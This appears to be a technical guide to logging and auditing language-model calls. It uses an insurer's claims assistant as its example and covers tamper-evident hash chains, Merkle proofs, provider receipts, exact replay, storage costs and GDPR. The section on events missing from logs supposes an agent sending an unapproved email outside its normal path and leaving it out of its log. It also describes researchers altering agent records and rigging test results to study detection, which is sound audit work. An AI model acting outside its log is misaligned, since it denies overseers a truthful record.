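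Recording only a hash makes sense when someone else reliably holds the content, or when the deployer isn't allowed to keep it. The insurer might delete a medical report but keep its hash, so that if the customer later produces a report, the insurer can check whether it is the same file. A plain hash protects short items poorly, because anyone who has it could hash every possible value and see which one matches. A typical year has only 365 dates to try, and short claim numbers can be guessed the same way.

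The deployer can combine these methods by storing each system prompt or message once, labeled with its hash, and listing the hashes in order in each call's record. This avoids saving the same history again each time the software resends it. But the hashes must point to the versions actually sent. If the scaffolding shortened an old tool result at step nine, the record for step nine must point to the shortened version.

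### A sample record for one call

The record below covers the second of the two calls made to answer the insurance employee's question. The first call returned a request for a claim lookup, which the software then ran. The insurer converts the four pages to images itself instead of sending the PDF, so that it knows their dimensions. All identifiers, times and version numbers are invented.

| Item | Content | Form |
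|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record r-88213, conversation c-2291, call 2 of 2, preceding record r-88212, provider's response ID | Full copy |
| User | u-5813; a separate, restricted file links this code to a name | Full copy of the code |
| Times (UTC) | Sent 3 December 2026, 09:14:07; response complete 09:14:16 | Full copy |
| Capture point | Outgoing side of the gateway | Full copy |
| Software | Assistant release 3.8.2, gateway 1.14, page-drawing library 5.2 | Reference |
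| Model | Requested: Claude Opus 5.5. Named in response: Claude Opus 5.5 | Full copy of both names |
| Settings | At most 2,000 output tokens; clearing of old results off; reject oversized images; all others omitted from the request | Full copy |
| System prompt | "Claims assistant", version 41, with the date and department filled in | Full copy of the filled text, plus reference to the template |
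| Messages as assembled | Earlier question; earlier answer; two emails, four images and the new question; lookup request; lookup result | Labels in the order sent, each leading to a full copy |
| Retrieved passages | Search phrase, date of the index, and for each email its ID, rank and the text inserted | Full copy |
| Tool definitions | Claim lookup, version 6 | Full copy, stored once |
| Tool result | Claim number sent, text returned, time of lookup | Full copy |
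| Source file | Letter.pdf, four pages, with its hash | Full copy |
| Images | Each page drawn at 130 dots per inch and sent at 1075×1520; 1092×1540 after padding by the provider (calculated) | Full copy of the images as sent |
| Input tokens reported | 12,380, of which the images should account for 8,580 | Full copy |
| Whole request | Hash of the exact data sent | Hash |
| Response | Complete, including the reason the model stopped | Full copy |
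| Known gaps | Wording that the provider adds for tools; any other inserted text; the token sequence | Note |

The padded image size is marked "calculated" because the insurer worked it out from Anthropic's published rule rather than observing it. If Anthropic later turns out to have changed the rule, a reader will know which number to distrust. The software omitted the remaining settings, so the provider's defaults applied. The settings entry records this omission because those defaults can change.

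The identifiers connect this record to the first call. Without them, an investigator would find a lookup result with no sign of what prompted it. When one agent hands work to another, the software that coordinates them has to pass the identifiers along, or the second agent's records can't be linked to the first's.

The record also holds the customer's letter and emails in full. Ezell and colleagues note that activity logs can include account logins and API keys that a user gave the agent. A complete record is therefore attractive to thieves and needs its own access controls. The insurer should remove its own API key, which is sent with the request but is not part of the model's input.

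### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

Many companies track the speed, cost and errors of their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data. Its basic unit is the *span*, which records the start and end of one operation, along with a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides fields for much of the sample record, including `gen_ai.system_instructions` for the system prompt, `gen_ai.input.messages` for the messages in the order sent, and separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded.

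The content fields are empty unless someone turns on content capture. According to *Inside the LLM Call*, a May 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's blog, the default data include only details such as model names, token counts and durations. For the insurer's call, the default span would show that Claude received 12,380 tokens and took nine seconds, but nothing about page three. With content capture on, the span also holds the messages, system prompt, tool descriptions, tool arguments and tool results.

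OpenTelemetry's reasons for the default are that prompts and outputs are sensitive and often large. Recording them can raise storage costs, conflict with regulations, or give engineers who only need to see error rates access to users' private messages. These are good reasons in a tool for monitoring performance, but a deployer may see a dashboard full of AI calls and wrongly assume that the inputs were recorded.

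The conventions describe three ways to handle content:

- Record none of it, which is the default.
- Put it in the span. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, such as in testing before release.
- Store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules.

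The last option is closest to the sample record, but it was unfinished in the April 2026 version, which had only a to-do note in place of a common format for references. So two companies could both follow the conventions and still be unable to open each other's links.

Even with content capture on, the log may be incomplete. Software may filter or shorten messages and still comply. An entry for a retrieved document needs only an ID and a relevance score, so the search span could lack the text of the insurer's two emails, although the message field should contain it. The monitoring software infers the provider's name and can get it wrong when one company's service imitates another's interface. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the project's fields from later in 2026, has no fields for image dimensions, the version of a system prompt or the hash of a source file, but a deployer can add them.

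The conventions are also still changing. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development", with no official release. The April text advised against recording tool definitions, which are part of the model's input, by default, while the later list advises only against recording their optional parts. Two spans from the same year may differ because the software followed different versions of the conventions, so a deployer should note which version it used.

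An update can even remove a useful span. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* describes a span for the raw exchange between the gateway and the provider, which is a very good capture point. The gateway stops producing that span if the deployer switches to the newest OpenTelemetry names, so anyone making the switch should check that the remaining spans hold the same content.

Other monitoring products have similar defaults. Grafana Labs' plugins for coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, record only the model, token use, tool names and timing unless the user opts in to more. By default, its developer kits do not record the full request to the provider or the full response.

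### What OpenAI and UiPath log

OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform gives organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT's education version logs that include what people wrote. OpenAI describes the logs as append-only, meaning that new entries never overwrite old ones, and intends them for audits, legal searches and detecting data leaks. OpenAI (2025) supplies scripts that download the logs by type and time range.

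Elastic, a software company whose product imports these logs, describes eight types. Several cover logins, administrative changes and security scans. CONVERSATION_MESSAGE holds individual messages from users and the assistant, with the author, model, tools used and content. APP_LOG holds requests to connected services and any results returned, and CODEX_LOG holds prompts, responses and tool calls from OpenAI's coding agent.

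If the insurer had used ChatGPT with a connected claims database, an investigator could probably recover the employee's question, the answer, the database request and its result. Reconstructing the full input to the model would be harder. Elastic's overview mentions no system prompt, no list of the earlier messages sent with each question, and no indication of which part of a long upload reached the model. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide to another import tool, lists stored memories in a table separate from the messages, so the investigator would have to work out which memories applied to which message.

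OpenAI also offers an interface for looking up current data, which can supply details that the logs only refer to. It returns the data as it stands at the time of the query, so if a user edits a custom assistant's instructions in November, a lookup in December may return the new instructions for a conversation from October.

Similar names make it easy to collect the wrong logs. According to Cribl, which makes software for routing such data, a customer has to select a "workspace" account to get conversation messages. An "organization" account provides only two types of log, and neither contains those messages. OpenAI's separate platform for developers also has "audit logs", but OpenAI says these cover administrative events, such as changes to users and API keys, not the content of requests.

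UiPath, an automation company, sells a product that uses language models to extract data from documents, which is close to what the insurer is doing. UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* describes a log that records the prompt, the model version, the file name, settings such as temperature (which controls how much a model's output varies), and the model's raw response. The log is on by default, though an administrator can turn it off, and it records much more than OpenTelemetry does.

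Unusually, UiPath also publishes a list of what the log omits, mainly the input and output of the steps before and after the model's extraction. The log records which preprocessing option the customer chose but not the result, so an investigator can't tell whether page three disappeared at that step. A file name doesn't help much either, since an office may receive many files called "letter.pdf". UiPath also shows each job as one entry even if it involved several model requests, so a reader may not be able to tell which request went wrong.

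UiPath usefully lets an administrator mask personal details before the request reaches the model, so the model and the log can both contain the masked text. OpenTelemetry, by contrast, allows a deployer's code to alter the content on its way into the log, so the model may have received a customer's name where the log has "[removed]". A deployer who redacts only the log has to note that in the log.

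### How gaps show up months later

Most logging mistakes cause no immediate trouble. The assistant still works and the log still fills up, so people notice what is missing only when they have a question about a particular call.

A common shortcut is to log a prompt's template but not the filled-in version. The insurer's log might contain "Answer using these emails:" followed by a placeholder. An investigator would learn that the software was supposed to insert emails, but the entry would look the same whether it inserted two emails, the wrong customer's emails or none.

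Capturing the input too early does more damage, because the record looks complete. Suppose the software logs the conversation and then cuts page three to fit the context window. Six months later, the investigator finds the deadline on page three of the log and concludes that the model overlooked it. The insurer might then pay for a different model and keep the faulty trimming code.

Sampling means keeping only a fraction of the data to save money. Suppose the insurer keeps one question in ten, chosen at random, and a dispute depends on three questions that an employee asked in a row. The chance that all three are in the log is one in a thousand. Some systems keep every call that ends in an error, but that wouldn't help here, because a call that returns the wrong deadline counts as a technical success. OpenTelemetry's remedy is that any code the deployer adds to store content elsewhere should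 run for every call, whether or not the sampling keeps the span.

Monitoring services also limit the size of each entry. Because the messages are in the order sent, cutting off the end of an entry removes the newest ones first. In the sample call, those are the claim lookup and its result. Some software instead shortens each message but keeps the entry's structure intact, so the entry still opens normally and looks complete. Storing each item's original length and hash next to the shortened text would at least show that text was lost.

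Links fail in a different way, because the content they lead to can change. If the record links to section 4 of the claims handbook, and the insurer has since rewritten that section, the reader will judge the model's answer against text it never received. A hash would reveal that the text had changed but wouldn't bring back the old version. For public documentation of tools, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. For example, a link to the main page of OpenTelemetry's conventions, recorded to explain the field names, would now lead to *Moved*, a short notice that the project no longer maintains that page.

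### Rebuilding a call from the record alone

A deployer can find most of these gaps in advance by asking someone who did not work on the logging to rebuild a call using only the record and the stored copies it points to. This person should not use live databases, the current prompt or help from colleagues, because by the time of a real investigation the databases and prompt may have changed and the colleagues may have left.

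1. Choose the calls. Take some at random, and add some difficult ones: a call with images, one with retrieved passages, one with a tool result, one after compaction and one that failed.
2. Make an answer key. While these calls run, a separate program saves an exact copy of each request as it leaves the building, and the second person doesn't see it.
3. Rebuild each request from the record, including the order of the messages and the images.
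4. Compare the rebuilt request with the saved copy. If they differ, find the first difference and trace it to a missing or wrong entry.
5. Send the rebuilt request to the provider's token-counting service, if there is one, and compare the result with the count in the record.
6. Ask the second person some plain questions. Did page three reach the model? Did the date in the answer come from the letter, an email or the claims database?

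Two requests with the same content will have different hashes if their spacing or field order differs. The deployer can avoid this by storing the exact data sent, or by converting both versions to one standard layout before hashing them. Token counts may also differ even when the content is the same, because some providers report tokens cached from an earlier call separately. The record's total has to include those tokens.

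Planting faults is also a useful test. In one test call, someone removes page three before the software assembles the request, and in another they change a date in the lookup result. The second person then has to work out from the record what was wrong. If they report that the model received all four pages, the insurer's capture point is too early.

A pass is stronger evidence when the test covers more calls. If 30 randomly chosen calls all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 passes with no failures. The difficult calls don't count towards either total, because they weren't chosen at random.

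The deployer should repeat the test after each major software release and include some records that are several months old. A record made yesterday may pass only because the handbook hasn't changed yet and the old drawing software is still installed.

This test compares inputs, whereas a replay compares answers, so it works even though a model may respond differently each time. It only checks the input up to the capture point. If the insurer rebuilds its request perfectly, it has established what it sent to Anthropic but hasn't resolved the entries under "known gaps". An organisation that runs an open-weight model can resolve most of them by comparing the rebuilt and stored token sequences.

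## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

If the insurer's record passes the rebuilding test, its own staff can rely on it. A customer who missed a deadline has less reason to trust it, because the insurer wrote and stores the record and could have edited it after the customer complained. An outsider might doubt four claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

| Claim | What supports it | What someone still has to trust |
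|---|---|---|
| The record has not changed since the software wrote it | Hashes, with a copy held outside the insurer's control | Whoever holds the outside copy |
| Nobody has removed an entry | Entries linked by their hashes, with the latest hash held outside | That every event reached the log in the first place |
| The software wrote it at the stated time | A signed timestamp from an outside service | The service's clock and its signing key |
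| It matches what the model processed | A receipt from the provider, trusted hardware or a replay | The provider, the chip maker or the replay setup |

### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint called a hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. So if the customer's lawyer has held a record's hash since December, the lawyer can hash the copy the insurer produces in June and see whether the hashes match.

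A *hash chain* lets one hash cover every entry in a log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the paper with the bank chatbot, comes with a small open-source library that builds one. The library computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

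| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request sent with pages 1 to 4 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Claims database returned "15 December" | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | Model answered "15 December" | b240 | 09fa |

Suppose the real deadline was 5 December, so the database was wrong. After the customer complains, someone at the insurer changes entry 2 to "5 December", which makes the mistake look like the model's.

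1. A checker recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e58d. The log still has b240, so the check fails.
2. The person replaces b240 with e58d. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 still gives b240 as the previous hash, so the check fails there.
3. The person corrects entry 3 too, which changes its own hash from 09fa to 4d13. Every entry now passes.

Only someone who kept a copy of 09fa can tell that anything happened. An insider can still rewrite a chained log, but outsiders need to keep only one short hash to detect it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that a full rewrite by a privileged insider can be detected only by checking the log against a hash kept outside the system, and it gives operators a way to fetch the latest hash and store it elsewhere.

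Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain, because the next entry refers to a hash that is no longer there, but deleting the last entry leaves the chain intact. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) ran 2,000 trials that each deleted one entry at random. The chain alone caught 88.2 percent of the deletions, and every miss was at the end of the log. When the software also periodically recorded the latest hash separately, it caught all of them.

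The 88.2 percent depends on the length of the test logs, which must have averaged only about eight or nine entries. In a log of a million entries, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one. But a person hiding something doesn't delete at random, and the newest entries are the easiest to remove. If the insurer sends its latest hash to an outsider once an hour, someone can still cut or rewrite any entry added since the last hash was sent.

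### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry against the latest hash of a chain requires working through every entry after it. A *Merkle tree* makes this check much shorter. For a log of four entries, the software hashes each entry to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and AB and CD to get a single *root*.

To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the insurer gives the checker that entry and two hashes, D and AB. The checker hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines CD with AB. If the result equals a root the checker already trusts, the entry was in the tree.

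The proof needs one hash for each level above the entries. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above them. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. The insurer could give a court one customer's call and its proof without handing over a million other entries.

The same structure can show that a newer log contains every entry from an older one, in the same order. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency already does both jobs for billions of certificates, the files that browsers use to check a website's identity.

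### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a piece of data, such as a root, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that data. If the insurer signs the root each day and gives it to an auditor, it can't later deny having signed it. The signature is much less useful if the insurer keeps the signed roots to itself, since it could alter the log and sign a new root.

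The checker must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because an attacker could sign a forged log with a new key and put the matching public key beside the signature. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that rejects a key supplied this way. Beshane also warns that a signer can show different versions of a log to different readers, and that nobody will notice unless the readers compare roots or an outside witness keeps them.

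The time in an entry comes from the insurer's own clock, so on its own it is only the insurer's claim. A timestamping service offers better evidence. The insurer sends the service a hash, and the service adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. Because the hash covers all the earlier entries, one timestamp shows that they all existed by that time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which packages the record of an agent's run, uses RFC 3161, a standard for these timestamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers.

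A timestamp shows that the data existed by a certain moment, but not that the software wrote the entry as soon as the event happened or that the entry was true. If the insurer produces an entry dated 3 December whose earliest timestamp is from 20 December, an outsider has no independent evidence for the 3 December date and should ask what happened in between.

### Hashing something others could guess

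Guessing also works on values longer than dates and short claim numbers. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and a computer that tries ten million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds, so publishing the hash of a nine-digit customer number practically reveals the number. Beshane gives the same warning about hashing data with few possible values.

The remedy is to add a long, secret random value to the number before hashing. A 32-byte value has far too many possibilities to try. The resulting hash is a *commitment*, which hides the number but prevents the insurer from later claiming it was a different one. To reveal the number, the insurer hands over both it and the random value, and anyone can recompute the hash. The insurer needs a new random value for each item, because otherwise one leak would expose every item to guessing. It also has to keep the random values, since without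 them it can't show what a commitment contains.

This matters even for entries that the insurer never discloses. A Merkle proof includes the hash of the neighbouring entry, so if that entry contains little more than a customer number, the proof for one customer could reveal another customer's number.

Separating the content from the hash also lets an organisation erase the content without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* clears old content and leaves the hashes in place.

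### What audit trails cost, and when to wait for the disk

Hashing itself takes little time. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that adding events to a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding them to an ordinary list in memory, but the software still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. That is roughly 22 millionths of a second per event, while the insurer's call to Claude took nine seconds. The library from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* should add little time too, although that paper describes the overhead as modest without measuring it.

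Waiting for storage takes longer. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before writing it to the disk. If the machine crashes or loses power before then, the log entry is lost, so an agent could send an email and leave no record of it. Beshane argues that any system must either wait for the disk before it acts or accept that some actions may leave no record.

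Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request against a policy, writes an entry and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field called `durable`, which is true only if the software waited for the disk. Beshane had published an earlier version with performance figures that its released code did not reproduce, and rebuilt the system around what the code could show. These are the new results, from a laptop-class chip with four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

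| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second | Is the entry safe after a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 | There is no entry |
| Write without waiting | 0.14 ms | 27,193 | Not guaranteed |
| Wait until the data are on disk | 16.0 ms | 240 | Yes, if the storage works as documented |
| Wait for the data and the file's details | 16.0 ms | 244 | Yes, on the same condition |

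The insurer might as well wait, because 16 milliseconds adds less than 0.2 percent to a nine-second call. The limit of about 240 requests a second would be a much bigger problem for a service that receives thousands. Adding workers didn't help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

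The software should already be logging each request before sending it, and that is the best moment to wait for the disk.

If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests rather than leave a gap in the log. When it restarts, it discards an unfinished last entry but will not open a log with a damaged entry or a missing entry number. Checking and sorting 100,000 entries took about a second. Building and signing a Merkle tree over the same number of entries took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one entry belonged to the tree took about 4 microseconds. The tests used a single machine, and a `durable` entry is still lost if that machine's disk breaks.

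Beshane's prototype and the *Audit Trails* library both store hashes and some other details rather than the full prompt, so a deployer who wants to rebuild the model's input has to store the text and images separately.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods can reveal an event that the software failed to record. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly lists completeness as something it does not try to achieve.

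Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account.

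Zhao gives a short proof of this, using two situations in which the agent's log is identical. In one, the agent sent only approved emails, and in the other it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both situations, so they can't safely conclude that every email was approved. A record from another source, such as the mail gateway, could distinguish the two situations.

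Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real software in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's scaffolding, then made the scaffolding leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when they were recorded. The team also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

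A record can have gaps even when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the scaffolding rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had lost tool calls in this or a similar way, though each record looked complete.

To detect alterations, Dai and colleagues add a second log, kept by a separate program that the scaffolding can't alter. This program copies everything that passes between the scaffolding and the model, and records which programs ran and which files changed. A script checks each log against the other. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the best AI reader, working from the agent's record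 alone, found about half of the alterations while raising few false alarms.

The second log also has to cover the agent's environment. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for any failed test result to be changed to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result the model saw. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and the separate note of how the test program ended exposed the change in all 11.

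The insurer could get much of this protection from its gateway, provided different teams run the gateway and the assistant. If the people who run the assistant can also edit the gateway's log, they still control both records.

The provider may hold another copy of the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the second log byte for byte. A deployer with zero data retention cannot make this check.

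### Evidence of what the model processed

For the insurer, the methods described so far cover only what happens before a request reaches Anthropic. The provider could help by signing a receipt for each call. *AEX* (2026) proposes a receipt with separate hashes for the request the customer sent, the request the provider ran after rewriting it, and the output. If the first two differ, the customer knows the request was changed. However, the second hash is optional and covers only the "publicly explainable" request, which may let a provider leave out confidential instructions.

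*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) goes further because it has to account for every token so that customers can check their bills. The provider publishes hashes that identify the model, the tokeniser, the program that puts requests into a standard form, and the serving setup. One check then links the material the provider received, the provider's changes to it, and the final model input. *EigenAI* (2026) adds a Merkle root for any documents or tool results the prompt refers to, which would cover the insurer's two emails and its claim lookup.

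Receipts can also protect against a dishonest or faulty gateway. In tests reported in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the checking software rejected receipts that were altered or swapped between requests, receipts with the wrong model name, and answers that were cut short.

A receipt makes it hard for the provider to change its account later, which is useful in a dispute. But it is still the provider's own statement, and the provider could sign a false hash on the day of the call. If the provider used a commitment, it could keep its hidden instructions secret and later reveal them to a court, which could check that they matched the commitment.

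Trusted hardware reduces the need to trust the provider. It keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer can check this signature before sending any data. If the measured software hashes the tokens just before they enter the model and signs that hash, the customer has strong evidence of what the model was shown.

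This slows inference only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and less with larger batches and inputs. But the signature shows only which software started. Somebody has to inspect that software to confirm that it hashes the right data, and everyone has to trust the chip maker.

In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* could replace that trust. It lets a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for a single token from a small model. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take about six days.

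### Why the same input can give different answers

Another way to check a record is to replay the recorded call. If the output matches the original, that supports the record. Models often choose words partly at random, but the operator can turn this off or record the *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices. Even then, the outputs may differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with no random choices and got 80 different outputs.

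The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size affects how the server groups these additions. So one customer's output can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny and usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ too. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers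 to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

### Making replays exact

Engineers can fix the order of the additions so that it doesn't depend on the batch. The company Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs this way in September 2025, with a performance overhead of about 61.5 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 percent.

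The slowdown from making outputs exactly reproducible has kept shrinking. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast calculation routines already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as its load changes. Their system fixes the choice of routine in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the exact modes built into two popular programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading open-weight model, describes routines that give the same result in any batch and calls their overhead in generating text negligible.

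Other systems save money by protecting only part of the work:

- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch's shape for one chosen request. A deployer would have to know in advance which calls it might need to replay.
- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, checks it with a fixed order of additions, and goes back if the two disagree.
- *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied. With two models, this meant rechecking about 15 and 19 percent of steps.

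These methods are for text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that batching also changes the output of image generators, and its authors knew of no comparable fix tested on those generators.

An exact replay needs more than the prompt and seed. Xin and colleagues also hold constant the model's weights and code, the version of the serving software, the type of chip, the way the model is split across chips, and their own system's settings. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can record all of these, but the insurer can't because Anthropic controls them. The insurer can resend the recorded request to Claude, but a different answer wouldn't show that the record was wrong.

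Even an exact match can be weak evidence. If the answer is only "15 December", the model might give it with or without page three of the letter. The investigator should also replay the call without page three. If the answer stays the same, the replay can't show whether the page was there. A long answer that quotes the page is much stronger evidence that it was.

### Checking an answer despite the variation

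Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for cases where an exact replay isn't possible. The checker needs the model's weights, the recorded input, the output and the seed. It runs the input and output through the model together, which is much faster than generating the answer again. At each position, every possible token gets a score:

score = model's preference for the token + temperature × random number from the seed

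The output token should be the one with the highest score. If it isn't, the checker measures the gap between the two scores. Suppose the highest-scoring token has 8.31. If the output token has 8.30, the mismatch is probably due to rounding, but a score of 3.10 suggests that the provider ran something different.

In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. When the researchers secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money, the method distinguished it from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens of output. A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needed only two tokens, but the provider has to save those fingerprints during the call. The fingerprints also don't show that the model chose the words, since a provider could write any text and compute matching fingerprints for it afterwards.

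Small changes were harder to detect. When the team allowed for normal differences between chip types, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the three models.

The experiments varied the model and its settings but not the prompts. The same comparison should also reveal a wrong input if the missing or added text had much effect on the answer, but it would need testing before anyone could assume it works equally well. The comparison also requires the model's weights, so for a closed model like Claude, only Anthropic or an auditor with access to its systems could run it.

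## How long to keep records: privacy and storage cost

Replays and hash checks work only while someone still has the recorded input. Suppose Claude reads the customer's letter on 3 December and the customer complains in March. If the insurer deletes its records after 30 days, the input is gone by 2 January, and any remaining hashes can't show whether page three reached the model.

Keeping everything for years would avoid this, but it would also put more sensitive information at risk. The letter may describe an injury, and the emails retrieved with it may name a doctor or neighbour who doesn't know the assistant exists. Other prompts may contain trade secrets, such as the insurer's pricing rules. The longer the insurer keeps these records, the more a thief or curious employee could read at once.

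### What six months of records cost

For text, storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete records early. Suppose the insurer builds an agent that handles a whole claim in 50 calls. The model's input grows evenly from 10,000 tokens in the first call to 200,000 in the last, because the scaffolding resends the history each time and adds new material. The average call carries 105,000 tokens, so the whole run carries

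50 × 105,000 = 5,250,000 tokens

A token of English text takes about four bytes to store, so full copies of all 50 inputs take 21 MB. But each call mostly repeats the one before, so only 200,000 of the tokens are distinct. If the insurer stores each message once and records each call as a list of message hashes, the text takes 0.8 MB. If each call adds two messages, the lists add roughly a tenth to that size.

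At 10,000 runs a day, the insurer has 1.83 million runs on file after 183 days. The storage costs in the table are based on 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage in its main US region. Prices vary by region and over time, and the costs change in proportion to the price.

| What the insurer stores | Per run | After 183 days | Cost per month at that point |
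|---|---|---|---|
| Text, full copy of every input | 21 MB | 38 TB | About $880 |
| Text, each message once | 0.8 MB | 1.5 TB | About $34 |
| Text and four page images, full copies | 121 MB | 221 TB | About $5,100 |
| Text and four page images, each item once | 2.8 MB | 5.1 TB | About $120 |

Storing even full copies of the text costs very little compared with running the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, so the input for one run would cost $52.50. Storing that run's text for six months costs about 0.3 cents. Providers discount repeated input, but even with a 90 percent discount, the input would still cost well over a thousand times as much as the storage.

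A half-megabyte page image that counts as 2,145 visual tokens takes about 230 bytes per token, compared with four for text. The lower two rows assume page images of that size, a four-page letter in each run, and scaffolding that resends all four images in every call. Software often converts images to text characters to fit them into a request, which makes them a third larger, so storing the exact data sent costs more than storing the image files.

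Compaction also changes how much storage a run needs. Suppose that after call 25 the software replaces the history with a 3,000-token summary and keeps the 10,000 tokens of instructions at the start. Later inputs are much shorter, so full copies of the run's text fall from 21 MB to about 12 MB, which includes the input to the call that wrote the summary. The distinct text stays at about 0.8 MB, because the insurer still needs a copy of the early history.

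Storing each message once saves much less space if the software writes the current time, to the second, into a 5,000-token system prompt. Every call then has a new version of the prompt, and the distinct text grows from 200,000 tokens to 445,000. Storing the time separately from the rest of the prompt avoids this.

Other charges can exceed the price of storage. Amazon charges about half a cent per thousand files written. At 500,000 calls a day, writing a separate file for each call would cost about $75 a month, more than twice the $34 for storing the text. Writing one file per run would cost $1.50. Monitoring services often charge for each gigabyte they take in. At 50 cents a gigabyte, sending full copies of the text would cost about $3,150 a month, and sending only the distinct messages would cost about $120.

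Storing each item once also helps protect privacy. The customer's letter appears once in the log instead of 50 times, so the insurer has fewer copies to protect and delete.

### What the GDPR requires of a log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including someone who is only mentioned in a prompt. Under the GDPR, the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* is a company that handles data for the controller. For claim letters, the insurer is the controller and Anthropic would normally be a processor. If a provider keeps prompts to protect its own service, it arguably becomes a controller too, and the insurer then has to justify giving it the data for that purpose.

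Under the GDPR's rule of *data minimisation*, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. A log with too little detail to show what the model received is not adequate, because the insurer holds personal data but cannot use them to investigate errors. The rule also forbids copying a customer's whole claims file into the log when the model received only two pages of it.

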